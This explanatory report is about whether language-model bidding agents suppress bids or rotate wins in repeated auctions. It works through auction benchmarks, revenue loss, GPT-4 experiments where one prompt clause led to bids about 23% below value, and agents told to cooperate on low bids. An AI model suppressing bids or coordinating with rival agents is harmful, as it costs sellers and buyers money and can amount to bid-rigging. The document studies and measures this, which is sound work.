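# Bid suppression and bid rotation by language-model agents in repeated auctions

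## Repeated auctions and how a language model bids in them

An auction sells an item, or awards a job, at a price set by the participants' bids. Many auctions recur among the same few participants. For example, a website sells advertising space every time someone opens a page, and a city buys road repairs every year. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, report that advertising platforms and marketplaces increasingly let agents choose the bid. An agent here is a program built on a large language model, which is software that reads and writes text. Bidders in such auctions could cost sellers money in two ways. In bid suppression, they offer less than they would if each cared only about its own profit in the auction at hand. In bid rotation, they take turns winning by not competing seriously when it is another bidder's turn.

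Two bidders might meet in the same sealed-bid auction 300 times. The item is always worth $1 to each of them, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. A language model chooses the bids on each side, and the two models cannot message each other. The seller wants to know whether the bidders are competing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran this repeated auction 24 times with OpenAI's GPT-4, at item values of 1, 3.2 and 10. Under one of their two sets of instructions, the agents often bid well below the item's value. Low bids alone don't show whether the agents were competing, because an agent may bid low out of ordinary profit-seeking, by mistake, or to avoid competing with the other bidder.

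### Auction formats

The 300-round case is a first-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who offers the full $1 gains nothing by winning, so bidders always have a reason to offer less, even though this risks losing.

In a second-price auction the highest bidder also wins, but pays the second-highest bid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains that the best bid in a single auction of this kind is one's own value, whatever the others do. If a bidder values the item at $1 and the rival bids 70 cents, a bid of $1 wins and the bidder pays 70 cents. A bid of 90 cents would win at the same price, while a bid of 60 cents would lose the auction and the 30-cent profit. Bidding more than $1 changes the result only when the rival has also bid more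 than $1, and then winning means a loss.

A bid below value is therefore odd under second-price rules but not first-price rules, and even under second-price rules it does not prove that the bidder is deliberately holding back. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four language models bid in one-off second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low on average, by between 50 cents (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). Error is the most natural explanation, because there was no later auction in which a rival could return the favour. The errors shrank when the researchers showed the models a rising price and asked at each step only whether to stay in or leave. Gemma's average gap fell to 30 cents. Models that reason at length before answering also err less. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level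 Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that one such model, GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when each bidder knew its own value.

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. Although there are no sealed bids, a bidder faces the same problem as in a first-price auction, which is to decide what to pay without knowing how far the others would have let the price fall.

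Procurement auctions work in reverse. Suppliers bid to do a job, and the lowest offer wins and sets the price the buyer pays. The academy's popular essay, *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), gives the example of household refuse collection, where the company with the contract has often won it by bidding lowest. The supplier's cost takes the place of a bidder's value in an ordinary auction, and a supplier who holds back from competing bids too high rather than too low. A Dutch procurement auction starts at a low price, which rises until a supplier agrees to do the work.

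In a double auction, buyers and sellers both bid. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated market with five buyers and five sellers of metal. In each round, the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a buyer at $94 and a seller at $92 trade at the midpoint, $93. Stock exchanges work similarly. If the sellers compete less, the buyers pay more, but they can respond through their own bids. An auctioneer facing two bidders in a first-price auction cannot respond this way within the round, so findings from double auctions do not apply directly to first-price auctions.

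### What bidders know and what they learn

A sensible bid also depends on how bidders value the item. With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and would not change that value after learning anyone else's. The academy's example is a charity dinner with a celebrity. With a common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Dealers bidding for a raw diamond each estimate what the cut stones will sell for, and the most optimistic dealer tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Careful bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate, so low bids in a common-value auction have an innocent explanation that the $1 auction lacks. Fish and colleagues fixed the value and told it to both agents, which makes low bids easier to interpret.

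A seller can set a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. In procurement, the reserve is the highest offer the buyer will accept. With a reserve of 60 cents on the $1 item, the two bidders could not bring the price below 60 cents, however little they competed. *Market-Bench* (2026) tests language models as retailers that bid for suppliers' stock in several rounds of sealed bids. Each item has a base price, such as 50 per unit, which acts as a reserve because the prompt forbids lower bids.

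Auctions also differ in what bidders learn after each round. An auctioneer may reveal only who won, or the winning bid, or every bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* that when Google moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. They simulated the two-bidder auction with Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm far simpler than a language model, and found that this information was enough to raise bids from well below value to competitive levels. The GPT-4 agents received much the same feedback. A loser learned the winning bid, and a winner learned what bid would have sufficed. With only two bidders, each could work out the other's bid after every round.

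### One round of bidding, step by step

Fish and colleagues printed the full text that one of their agents received in round 3, which shows how simple such an agent can be. The text begins by instructing the model to help a user place a bid, to make the user's long-run profit its top priority, and to try many strategies, keeping in mind that lower bids mean lower payments. It then gives the item's value, $1.

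Two short files of notes follow, one for plans and one for insights. The model wrote both in the previous round. In this case, it had written that competition looked weak and that it would test a much lower bid.

The record of past rounds, up to the last 100, follows the notes. In round 1 the agent bid 90 cents and won, making a profit of 10 cents, when a bid of 30 cents would have been enough to win. In round 2 it bid 40 cents and lost to a bid of 50 cents.

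The model now has to fill in a template with its observations, then new plans and insights, which overwrite the old ones, and finally its bid as a bare number. Ordinary software extracts the number, and repeats the request up to ten times if the answer does not fit the template. The auction program compares the two bids and adds the result to each agent's record, and the next round begins.

The model itself retains nothing between rounds, so any continuity the agent has comes from the notes and the record. The researchers tested the effect of the notes in a simpler task, where a single seller set prices and faced no rival. All 12 runs with the notes settled on the most profitable price, compared with 6 of 12 when both files were wiped after every round. This task was not an auction, but the result suggests that an agent without notes is a weaker optimiser.

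Clearing an agent's notes may not end a pricing pattern. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, a much more recent model, in which sellers in a double auction could chat and the experimenters later cleared some sellers' memory. Those sellers read the public record of trades and matched the last price, and every session stayed at that price for all ten remaining rounds. Only one session had been trading clearly above the competitive price when the memory was cleared, so the prices that persisted were mostly ordinary, but the same mechanism would also preserve a collusive price.

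In another design, Agrawal and colleagues gave each agent a memory store, to which it could add one entry per round, and a scratchpad for strategy. Sellers could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, through a channel the researchers could switch off. Such a channel makes a large difference to how a pattern of bids can be interpreted, because it lets bidders agree explicitly on who wins instead of only reacting to what they see.

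A model's written reasoning is evidence of how it chose its bid, but not a complete record of the computation. Zhu and colleagues found that prompts that improved the bids did not correspondingly improve the understanding the models expressed in their short plans. Khaleti and colleagues gave six small open models a menu of bids with the chance of winning at each, so they could find the best bid by arithmetic. The models sometimes chose a different bid even when their own written figures ranked the best one first, and their mistakes tended towards the highest bid on the menu. These were single decisions with no live rival. The tendency to bid high is the opposite of the underbidding in the second-price experiments, which is one reason to be careful about generalizing that language models bid high or low.

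A firm that uses such an agent chooses the model, writes the instructions, states the value or cost, and decides how much of the record to include and whether notes persist. It can also cap the length of the reasoning and choose how to request the final answer, which can affect performance. For one model in the tests by Khaleti and colleagues, letting the reasoning section close before requesting the answer raised its score from 42% to 84% of the improvement an exact calculator would bring. The auctioneer sets the format, the reserve price and the feedback. The model produces the reasoning and the bid, though the firm can check a bid and override it. Control is also often split between the firm and a vendor, because the firm may have bought the agent and be unable to change its internal workings.

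The interpretation of low bids depends on what the agents were told to do. In a bidding game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters told agents to establish low-bid cooperation, signal it with low bids, and punish a rival who took advantage. The agents lowered their bids, which shows that models can carry out such a plan but is little evidence of what they do unprompted. Fish and colleagues put nothing about cooperation or retaliation into their auction prompt, so low bids there need another explanation. The firm is still responsible in both cases. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said "'The model did it' is not compliance" at an antitrust conference in 2026.

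### Why repetition matters

The standard theoretical prediction for an auction with only one round is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each bidder, such that no bidder could do better by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash set out the idea in 1950. We can use this prediction as a baseline to see what a second round adds.

Suppose two bidders compete for the $1 item in a single first-price auction, with bids in whole cents and ties broken by a coin toss. If both bid 50 cents, each wins half the time and makes 50 cents when it wins, so each expects to make 25 cents. But either could bid 51 cents, win for certain and make 49 cents, so two bids of 50 cents are not an equilibrium. Outbidding the other bidder also pays at 60 cents and at 80 cents, and it stops paying only when both bids are within a cent or two of $1. At that point the seller collects nearly the whole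 value and the bidders earn almost nothing.

When the auction repeats, a bidder who jumps to 51 cents gains 24 cents in that round, but the rival sees the bid and can bid 90 cents in the rounds that follow. The bidder then loses about 25 cents in every later round in which the two would otherwise have shared the item at 50. A bidder who gives enough weight to those later rounds does better to keep bidding 50 cents. The repeated auction therefore has many equilibria that a single auction lacks, as Banchio and Skrzypacz explain. Bids stay low in some of them, and in others the bidders take turns winning, which requires them to learn only who won each round.

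This restraint would break down if the bidders knew which round was last. If it were round 300, nobody could respond to a high bid in that round, so each bidder would compete. That would remove the reason for restraint in round 299, and so on back to the first round. The prompt in the GPT-4 experiment did not state the number of rounds.

This argument shows that bidders can profit from restraint without communicating, so the seller cannot rule it out merely because the agents had no way to talk. It does not show that language models reason this way, or that low bids in a repeated auction depend on the threat of retaliation.

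### The forms of bid-rigging that authorities list

Competition authorities met these problems in human bidders long ago. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names four common forms in its *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement*:

- Cover bidding: a company submits an offer that it means to lose, too expensive or with terms the buyer cannot accept, so that the tender looks competitive.
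- Abstention: a company agrees not to bid, or withdraws its bid, so that the designated winner gets the contract.
- Bid rotation: the companies keep bidding but agree to take turns as the winner.
- Market allocation: the companies divide up customers, regions or contracts and agree not to compete for each other's share.

Officials use "bid suppression" to mean not bidding, rather than bidding low. Forms of bid rigging can also be combined, and a rotation often relies on cover bids from the companies whose turn it is not to win. The OECD warns in particular about frequent, similar tenders, because cartel members can divide the contracts among themselves and punish a member that cheats by competing for the contracts meant for it.

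Most of these descriptions concern suppliers, but the same conduct occurs among buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), a primer for investigators, includes the example of property speculators who held down prices at foreclosure auctions. The primer also stresses that the crime is the agreement, whether or not it succeeds. Prosecutors can prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence, including bids that show business rotating among competitors, but they must establish a mutual understanding between independent parties. In the 300-round auction, only bids pass between the two agents, and a run of low bids would cost the seller money without showing that the agents had such an understanding.

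## Ordinary bid shading, suppressed bids and lost revenue

### Two meanings of bid suppression

Competition lawyers use the term "bid suppression" differently from researchers who study bidding algorithms. The US Department of Justice uses it for cases where firms agree not to bid, and adds in a separate primer that a firm that stays out may receive a subcontract or a payoff in return. This kind of suppression requires an agreement, and the firm that stays out is missing from the list of bidders.

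In research on bidding algorithms, "bid suppression" means that every bidder takes part but the bids are too low. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, applies the term to any shortfall in the seller's revenue, whatever its cause. The same shortfall could come from a program that has tried too few bids, one that is saving a limited budget, or one that has learned to punish its rivals.

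From here on, bid suppression means bidding below the competitive benchmark, the bid that theory predicts for a profit-seeking bidder in a single auction. The term describes the size of a bid, not the bidder's intent. Bid shading, or bidding below value to keep a profit, counts as suppression only when the bid falls below the benchmark. It is therefore important to calculate the benchmark correctly, especially since it can differ widely between auctions that look alike.

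### Calculating the competitive benchmark

When two bidders both know that the item is worth v to each of them, the benchmark is v, as in the $1 auction.

The smallest allowed increase in a bid affects this result. Rawat's simulated bidders typically bid in steps of 10 cents for an item worth $1. If two of them bid 80 cents, each wins half the time and expects to make 10 cents. A bidder who moves up to 90 cents wins for certain but still makes 10 cents. Bids of 80 cents are therefore consistent with competition when the steps are this large, but they would be clearly suppressed if the steps were one cent.

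The benchmark is much lower when bidders do not know each other's values. Suppose each of two bidders has a private value between $0 and $1, with every value equally likely, and the rival bids half of its own value. A bid of b then wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b as long as b is no more than 50 cents. The expected profit is the margin multiplied by the chance of winning:

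(v − b) × 2b

The bidder's expected profit is largest when b is half of v. For example, a bidder with a value of 80 cents who bids 40 cents wins 80% of the time and expects to make 32 cents. A bid of 30 cents has a larger margin but wins only 60% of the time, and a bid of 50 cents always wins but has a smaller margin, so both earn 30 cents on average. Bidding half of one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

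By the same reasoning, each of N bidders should bid (N − 1)/N times their value, which is two thirds of it with three bidders and 90% with ten. The highest of N values averages N/(N + 1), so the seller's expected revenue is (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is one third of a dollar with two bidders and half a dollar with three. A second-price auction brings in the same amount on average, although its bids are higher.

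The right bid also depends on the lowest possible value. In the general formula that Shah and colleagues use, a bidder subtracts 1/N of the difference between its value and the lowest possible value. If two bidders' values lie between 50 cents and $1, a bidder with a value of 60 cents should bid 55 cents. A bid of 30 cents would lose, because the rival would never bid that low.

A seller therefore cannot tell whether a bid at half of value is suspicious without knowing how many bidders there are and what they know. A bidder who values the item at $1 and faces one rival with an unknown value between $0 and $1 should bid 50 cents. If both bidders know that the item is worth $1 to each of them, a 50-cent bid is only half of the benchmark. The same bid would also be far too low against nine rivals with unknown values.

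In procurement, the bidder adds a margin to its cost. Suppose there are two suppliers, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. A supplier with cost c should offer (1 + c)/2, halfway between its cost and the highest possible cost. The lower of the two costs averages one third of a dollar, so the buyer expects to pay two thirds. A supplier with a cost of 40 cents should offer 70 cents, so an offer of 90 cents would be inflated. If both suppliers knew that they had the same 40-cent cost, even 70 cents would be inflated, because competition would push the price down to about 40 cents.

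These formulas assume that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit, and that each bidder expects its rivals to follow the same formula. Language-model agents may not meet either assumption.

### Lost revenue and lost value

Revenue loss is what the seller would have received under the competitive benchmark minus what it actually received. In procurement, it is the amount the buyer overpays relative to that benchmark. Efficiency depends instead on who gets the item. An auction loses efficiency when the item goes to someone who values it less than another bidder does, or when the job goes to a supplier with a higher cost than another bidder.

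Suppose the two bidders with private values between $0 and $1 take turns winning at a price of zero. The seller's revenue falls from 1/3 to 0, while the bidders' joint profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so they gain only half of what the seller loses. The total value created falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because half of the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

| Two bidders in a first-price auction | Seller's revenue | Bidders' joint profit | Total value |
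|---|---|---|---|
| Private values, competitive benchmark | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Private values, both bid a quarter of their value | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Private values, turns at a price of zero | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Known value of 1, competitive benchmark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Known value of 1, turns at a price of zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bids can also be too low without loss of efficiency. If both bidders offer a quarter of their value instead of half, the bidder with the higher value still wins every time. The bidders make as much as they would by taking turns at a price of zero, but the seller still collects 1/6. An observer who saw only the bidders' profits could not tell which of the two strategies they were using.

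When an item has the same known value to every bidder, the total surplus is the same whoever wins it. Low bids then transfer money from the seller to the bidders without reducing that surplus. The experiment with two GPT-4 agents used a fixed, shared value, so it can measure lost revenue but not lost efficiency.

The same arithmetic applies to suppliers. If the two suppliers take turns winning at $1, the buyer pays that instead of an expected 67 cents. The average cost of doing the work rises from 33 cents to 50 cents, because the cheaper supplier gets only half the jobs.

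A seller cannot measure the loss from one auction when values vary. If the two private values are 20 cents and 10 cents, full competition produces a price of only 10 cents. An experimenter who knows the values can calculate this competitive price for each round, but a real seller usually has to estimate it, which makes the measured loss less certain.

### How language models bid in a single auction

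If language models depart from the benchmark in a one-shot auction, the cause must be something other than coordination over future rounds.

Shah and colleagues tested five models in first-price and second-price auctions. Each auction had three bidders, all running the same model, with private values from $0 to $49. The researchers told each model that it could bid only once and should maximize its expected profit. The benchmark bid was two thirds of a bidder's value in the first-price auction and the full value in the second-price auction. The human figures are approximate because the researchers reconstructed human bids from averages published in earlier laboratory experiments.

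The table shows the average distance from the benchmark as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The directions cover only bids that differed from the benchmark by more than 2%.

| Bidder | First-price: average distance | First-price: direction | Second-price: average distance | Second-price: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8% | 68% too high | 5.6% | 92% too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 86% too high | 8.7% | 81% too low |
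| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 98% too high | 9.7% | 67% too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 90% too high | 3.0% | all too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | no misses | 0.2% | one bid too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 82% too low | 54.9% | 94% too low |

In the first-price auction, GPT-4o's bids were on average about $4.50 away from the benchmark bid, which averaged about $16.30. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly bid too high, as people do. Overbidding is the opposite of suppression and would cost the bidders money rather than the seller. Only Llama, the smallest of the five models, mostly bid too low. In second-price auctions, most of the models bid too low, while people bid too high. Claude was the exception in this experiment, but it bid slightly too low on average in the one by Zhu and colleagues, so the direction of its error does not seem dependable.

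GPT-4o bids too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price auctions because it seems to have a habit of bidding somewhat below value, which it hardly adjusts to the payment rule. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in thousands of short plans that the model wrote before bidding. It planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price plans and 68% of second-price plans. Its bids averaged 82% of value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price auctions, whereas the benchmarks with three bidders are 67% and 100%.

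GPT-4o's habit of bidding low could produce a misleading result in the repeated $1 auction. The benchmark there is the full $1, so a model that bid 82 cents out of habit would appear to suppress its bid by 18 cents. If both bidders used the same model, the seller would lose 18 cents a round without either bidder responding to the other. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o's habit carries over to that auction, but comparing bids only with the theoretical benchmark could not rule it out.

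Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones do better. In second-price auctions with the standard description of the rules, Zhu and colleagues found an average error of only 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when they described the same auction but called the payment a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, the model derived the (N − 1)/N formula, which is correct for a first-price auction but not a second-price one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not make this mistake.

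Errors can also raise bids, as they did when Khaleti and colleagues had six small models choose bids from a menu. With reasoning limited to 768 tokens, the models' wrong choices cost bidders 7% to 17% of the profit that an exact calculator would have earned on the eBay data. For four of the six models, the highest bid on the menu made up 40% to 48% of the wrong choices, compared with about 18% if they had erred at random.

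Poor arithmetic accounted for at most 5% of the shortfall in five of the models and 22% in the sixth, Granite-8B. More often, a model reached the token limit before finishing its calculations, or had already calculated the best bid but chose another. With up to 4,096 tokens, the five models tested at this limit recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over answering without reasoning. A tight limit on reasoning can therefore change bids substantially, and in this task it tended to benefit the seller.

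Models also bid too much when no bidder knows the item's value. Shah and colleagues ran first-price auctions in which GPT-4o bidders each received a noisy estimate of a common value. With four bidders, the winner lost $2.54 on average, and 24% of winners made a profit. With seven bidders, the average loss was $5.55 and no winner made a profit. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports a similar winner's curse for ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents with high estimates, even though they shaded their bids somewhat. Feedback on past auctions reduced the problem. In a common-value auction, falling bids may therefore mean that agents are learning to stop overpaying.

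Shah and colleagues also checked whether repetition alone changes how GPT-4o bids. The model played 15 rounds with new private values each time and saw all the earlier bids. In first-price auctions, the average distance from the benchmark was 25.2% in both the first five and the last five rounds. In second-price auctions, it rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

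This is mild evidence against the idea that GPT-4o drifts towards lower bids whenever an auction repeats. The test was not well suited to finding coordination, though. The prompt included the number of rounds, which gives bidders less reason to hold back, and a warning against assuming that patterns would repeat. Because values changed every round, a bidder could not easily tell whether a rival was holding back or had a low value. The measure also did not distinguish bids above the benchmark from bids below it.

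### Innocent causes of low bids

Ordinary competition explains many low bids, as the case of two private values shows. It can explain low bids even when both bidders know that the item is worth $1. Suppose an agent believes that its rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. A bid of b dollars then wins with probability b and earns 1 − b if it wins, so a bid of 50 cents maximizes expected profit. If the rival is actually bidding close to $1, the agent has misjudged it, but the agent is still trying to win as profitably as it can. An agent that has seen its rival bid 30 cents several times may also bid 31 cents just to beat it. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* makes the related point that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to a language model that does not follow the equilibrium.

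In theory, a bidder who dislikes risk bids more in a first-price auction, giving up some profit to reduce the chance of losing, while a bidder who enjoys risk bids less. In a second-price auction, both should bid full value. Models told to be cautious do not follow this theory. Zhu and colleagues instructed models to act like someone who would pay only $4 for a coin toss that pays $0 or $10. In second-price auctions, the models' average bid fell from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below it, and all four models moved further from bidding full value. A firm that tells its bidding agent to avoid risk might therefore lower its bids without intending to.

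Instructions about rivals can have a similar effect. Asking models to consider what the other bidders would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, and bids fell further below value on average. Prompts in repeated auctions often draw attention to a rival's past bids, so some of the underbidding there could come from the prompt itself.

Budgets can also lower bids without collusion. Many automated advertising bidders use pacing, which lowers their bids when they are spending too fast. In one version that Rawat simulated, a bidder divides its value by 1 + μ, where μ rises when the bidder overspends. At μ = 1, a bidder with a value of $1 bids 50 cents, regardless of how many rivals it faces or what they do.

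A seller who mistakes pacing for collusion may choose the wrong remedy. In Rawat's simulations, second-price auctions brought in more revenue than first-price auctions when the bidders were contextual bandits, learning programs that adjust their bids to the information they receive each round. First-price auctions brought in more when the bidders were pacing a budget, so a seller who switched to second-price rules to fight supposed collusion would have lost revenue. None of these bidders were language models, but a firm can also give a language model a budget.

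### Controls for repeated experiments

Coordination is only one possible cause of low bids, so a repeated-auction study needs a control that removes it and keeps the other causes. The most direct control is to run the same model in a single auction with the same values, bidding rules and general instructions, and tell it that no others will follow. If bids average 82 cents in this control and 60 cents in the repeated $1 auction, only 22 cents of the 40-cent shortfall appeared with repetition, because bids were already 18 cents below $1 in the single auction.

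Comparing repeated bids with the control can also reveal restraint that the formula alone would not. Suppose a model bids 82% of its value in a single auction with three bidders, as GPT-4o did, but 67% when the auction repeats. The repeated bids match the competitive benchmark, so they do not count as suppressed, but the seller receives almost a fifth less than the model would have paid in a single auction.

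A single-auction control does not account for learning, since an agent in a repeated auction can lower its bids after discovering that it has been paying too much. To measure this effect, researchers can have one language model bid for many rounds against a programmed rival that never reacts to it. The rival's bids should vary, because if it always bid $1 for a $1 item, the agent would earn nothing from any bid up to $1, and researchers would learn little from its choice. If the rival's bids are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the agent's best bid is 50 cents, and researchers can see whether the agent finds it.

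If the bids of two live agents settle well below those in both controls, learning and habit become less likely explanations. The agents may still be reacting to each other without a threat of retaliation, for instance if each copies the other's last bid. To find out what keeps the bids low, researchers would have to change one agent's bid during the repeated auction and watch how the other responds.

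## Low bids without communication: the experiments

### GPT-4 bidders under two sets of instructions

Few experiments have had language models bid against each other repeatedly with no way to exchange messages. The most informative is the 300-round auction that Fish and colleagues ran with GPT-4 and describe in an appendix to the August 2026 version of their paper. They collected the data in March 2024, so the model is now very old, but the simple design makes the seller's loss easy to measure.

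The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions, which differed in a single clause. In the low-bid text, they asked the model to keep in mind that lower bids mean lower payments, and therefore higher profits when it wins. In the high-bid text, they asked it to keep in mind that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true of any first-price auction. In both texts, they told the model to settle on a strategy only when confident that the strategy earned the most.

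Both bidders in a run worked from the same text. The researchers ran each text four times at each of the three item values, for a total of 12 runs per text.

With the low-bid text, the agents often bid well below the item's value v, and each made an average profit of 0.115v per round. With the high-bid text, they bid close to v and made 0.006v. The researchers compared only one bidder from each run, because the two bidders in an auction affect each other's profits, and the difference was still too large to put down to chance.

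The seller's receipts follow from these profits. One bidder wins the item in every round and gains v minus the price, while the other gains nothing. Whoever wins, the price is therefore v minus the two profits added together:

price = v − (profit of one bidder + profit of the other)

With the low-bid text this gives v − 2 × 0.115v, or 0.77v on average. With the high-bid text it gives about 0.99v.

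| Two bidders, known value v | Profit per bidder | Seller's receipts | Revenue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0 | v | 0 |
| GPT-4, high-bid text | 0.006v | 0.99v | 0.01v |
| GPT-4, low-bid text | 0.115v | 0.77v | 0.23v |
| Sharing the item at a price of zero | 0.5v | 0 | v |

On a $1 item, the seller lost 23 cents a round under the low-bid text and about 1 cent under the high-bid text. With the low-bid text, the bidders earned only a little under a quarter of what they could have made by getting the item for free and sharing it. The high-bid result is close to ordinary competition, since two agents that both bid 99 cents would each make an average of half a cent (0.005v).

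### Coordination, or failure to outbid?

The low-bid runs clearly show bid suppression, but the reason for it is harder to establish. Suppose a rival keeps bidding 77 cents for the $1 item. An agent that also bids 77 cents wins half the time and makes 11.5 cents a round on average, which matches the average profit in the experiment. If it bid 78 cents, it would win every time and make 22 cents. The agent may pass up this gain because it expects the rival to respond, or it may not have noticed that outbidding is more profitable.

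Missing information does not explain such a failure, because agents learned the winning bid after losing. An agent that bid 50 cents and lost to 77 could work out that 78 would have won. GPT-4 could also bid competitively, as it did when given the high-bid text. It could optimise against an unchanging environment too. When it set prices with no rival, it earned 99% of the highest possible profit in almost every round after the first hundred.

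The wording probably did not change what the agents knew, either. Fish and colleagues also compared two instruction texts in their main experiment, where the agents posted prices instead of bidding. Only one text mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. They asked new agents given each text whether that was true, and all 20 answers for each text were yes. They did not repeat this check for auctions, but GPT-4 presumably knew that higher bids win more often whichever text it had.

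Even so, an agent can know that a higher bid wins more often without working out that it would earn more. The model may have searched mainly among low bids because of the low-bid text, or it may have treated that text as advice. The high-bid runs show that GPT-4 had no fixed habit like GPT-4o's in single auctions, since one clause was enough to bring its bids close to v.

To show coordination, the researchers would need evidence that each agent's low bids depended on the other's behaviour. In their appendix, they report how much the agents bid and earned, but not how one agent's bids changed after the other's. They analysed the agents' written reasoning in the pricing experiment, where worries about a price war helped keep prices high, but did not report the same analysis for the auctions.

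The appendix also does not report which agent won each round, so it provides no evidence for or against bid rotation. If the two agents took turns winning at 77 cents, each would make 23 cents every other round, an average of 11.5 cents per round. They would average the same profit if they tied at 77 cents every round and a coin toss decided the winner. The seller would receive 77 cents per round in both cases.

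Pairing an agent given the low-bid text with one given the high-bid text would have helped to separate the explanations. The agent with the low-bid text would lose nearly every round until it raised its bid. If it kept bidding low, it would seem to be fixated on low payments. If it quickly moved up towards v, its low bids in the original runs would look more like a response to a rival that was also bidding low. All 24 runs used matching texts, and the researchers did not run a single-auction control.

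Fish and colleagues call their results algorithmic collusion, a term they use for any outcome that is better for the firms than competition and that algorithms produce without people designing them to. The auction result fits this broad definition, but it does not show tacit coordination in the narrower sense, where bidders hold back because they are reacting to each other.

### How far the wording matters

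A firm could write either set of instructions in good faith, and a regulator would find nothing improper in either. In this experiment, the choice between them changed the seller's revenue by about 22 cents per dollar of value.

Later work on posted prices rather than auctions suggests that this sensitivity is not limited to GPT-4. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the pricing experiment's comparison of two texts. The text that had led to higher prices with GPT-4 did so again, although the prices were further from the monopoly level.

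Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a much newer model, but only on pricing. Its average profit in the last 50 rounds was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under one-round competition and 33.75 under a monopoly, so better reasoning did not remove the high prices. In auctions, newer models could bid higher or lower than older ones. A model that calculates well should be quicker to outbid 77 cents with 78, but also quicker to avoid a bidding war that would leave both sides with nothing. GPT-5-mini bid nearly perfectly in the single auctions that Shah and colleagues ran, but this does not show which effect is stronger, because a bidder in a single auction has no reason to hold back.

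Explicit instructions to bid low are a different matter. Yao, Chen and Zhang, in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Under their rules, each bidder receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If two bidders bid x and y and the whole resource is worth 2 to each of them, the first bidder's profit is:

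2x / (x + y) − x

In a single round, both bidders bid 0.5 in equilibrium, and each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9, and the seller's receipts fall from 1.0 to 0.2.

The prompt told the agents to cooperate on low bids, as described earlier, and included the point that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and the costs would drop. In one run, an agent that had cut its bid to 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2 decided to stay there and invite the rival to match it. In the two-bidder trials that the researchers plot, the agents ended at or near the outcome with the highest joint profit.

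Other prompts did not have this effect. Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit moved to the one-round equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds, without the advice on cooperating, changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. The authors conclude that language models tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, but their comparison does not support so broad a claim for the bidding game.

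The payment rule also makes cooperation easier than in a first-price auction, because a bidder gains proportionally less by raising its bid. When both bidders bid 0.1, the most profitable one-round move is to bid about 0.35, which raises a bidder's profit by about a third, from 0.9 to about 1.21. In a first-price auction for a $1 item, the winner takes the whole item, so if both bid 10 cents, a bidder who moves to 11 cents nearly doubles its expected profit, from 45 to 89 cents. Cooperation in the larger groups also depended on what the agents could see, and it failed when they learned only the total of the bids, even though the total was enough to calculate their profits.

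### Low bids from simple learning programs

Fish and colleagues took their auction from Banchio and Skrzypacz, who had two Q-learning programs bid for an item worth $1 to both. The programs are simple enough that researchers can trace why their bids stay low.

Each program could choose among 19 bids, from 5 to 95 cents, and kept a running estimate of how much each bid would earn in the long run. In most rounds it chose the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tried another at random. After each round it updated the estimate for the bid it had just made:

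new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + γ × highest current estimate)

The learning rate α (0.05) controls how fast new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ (0.99) sets how much next round's profit counts relative to this round's.

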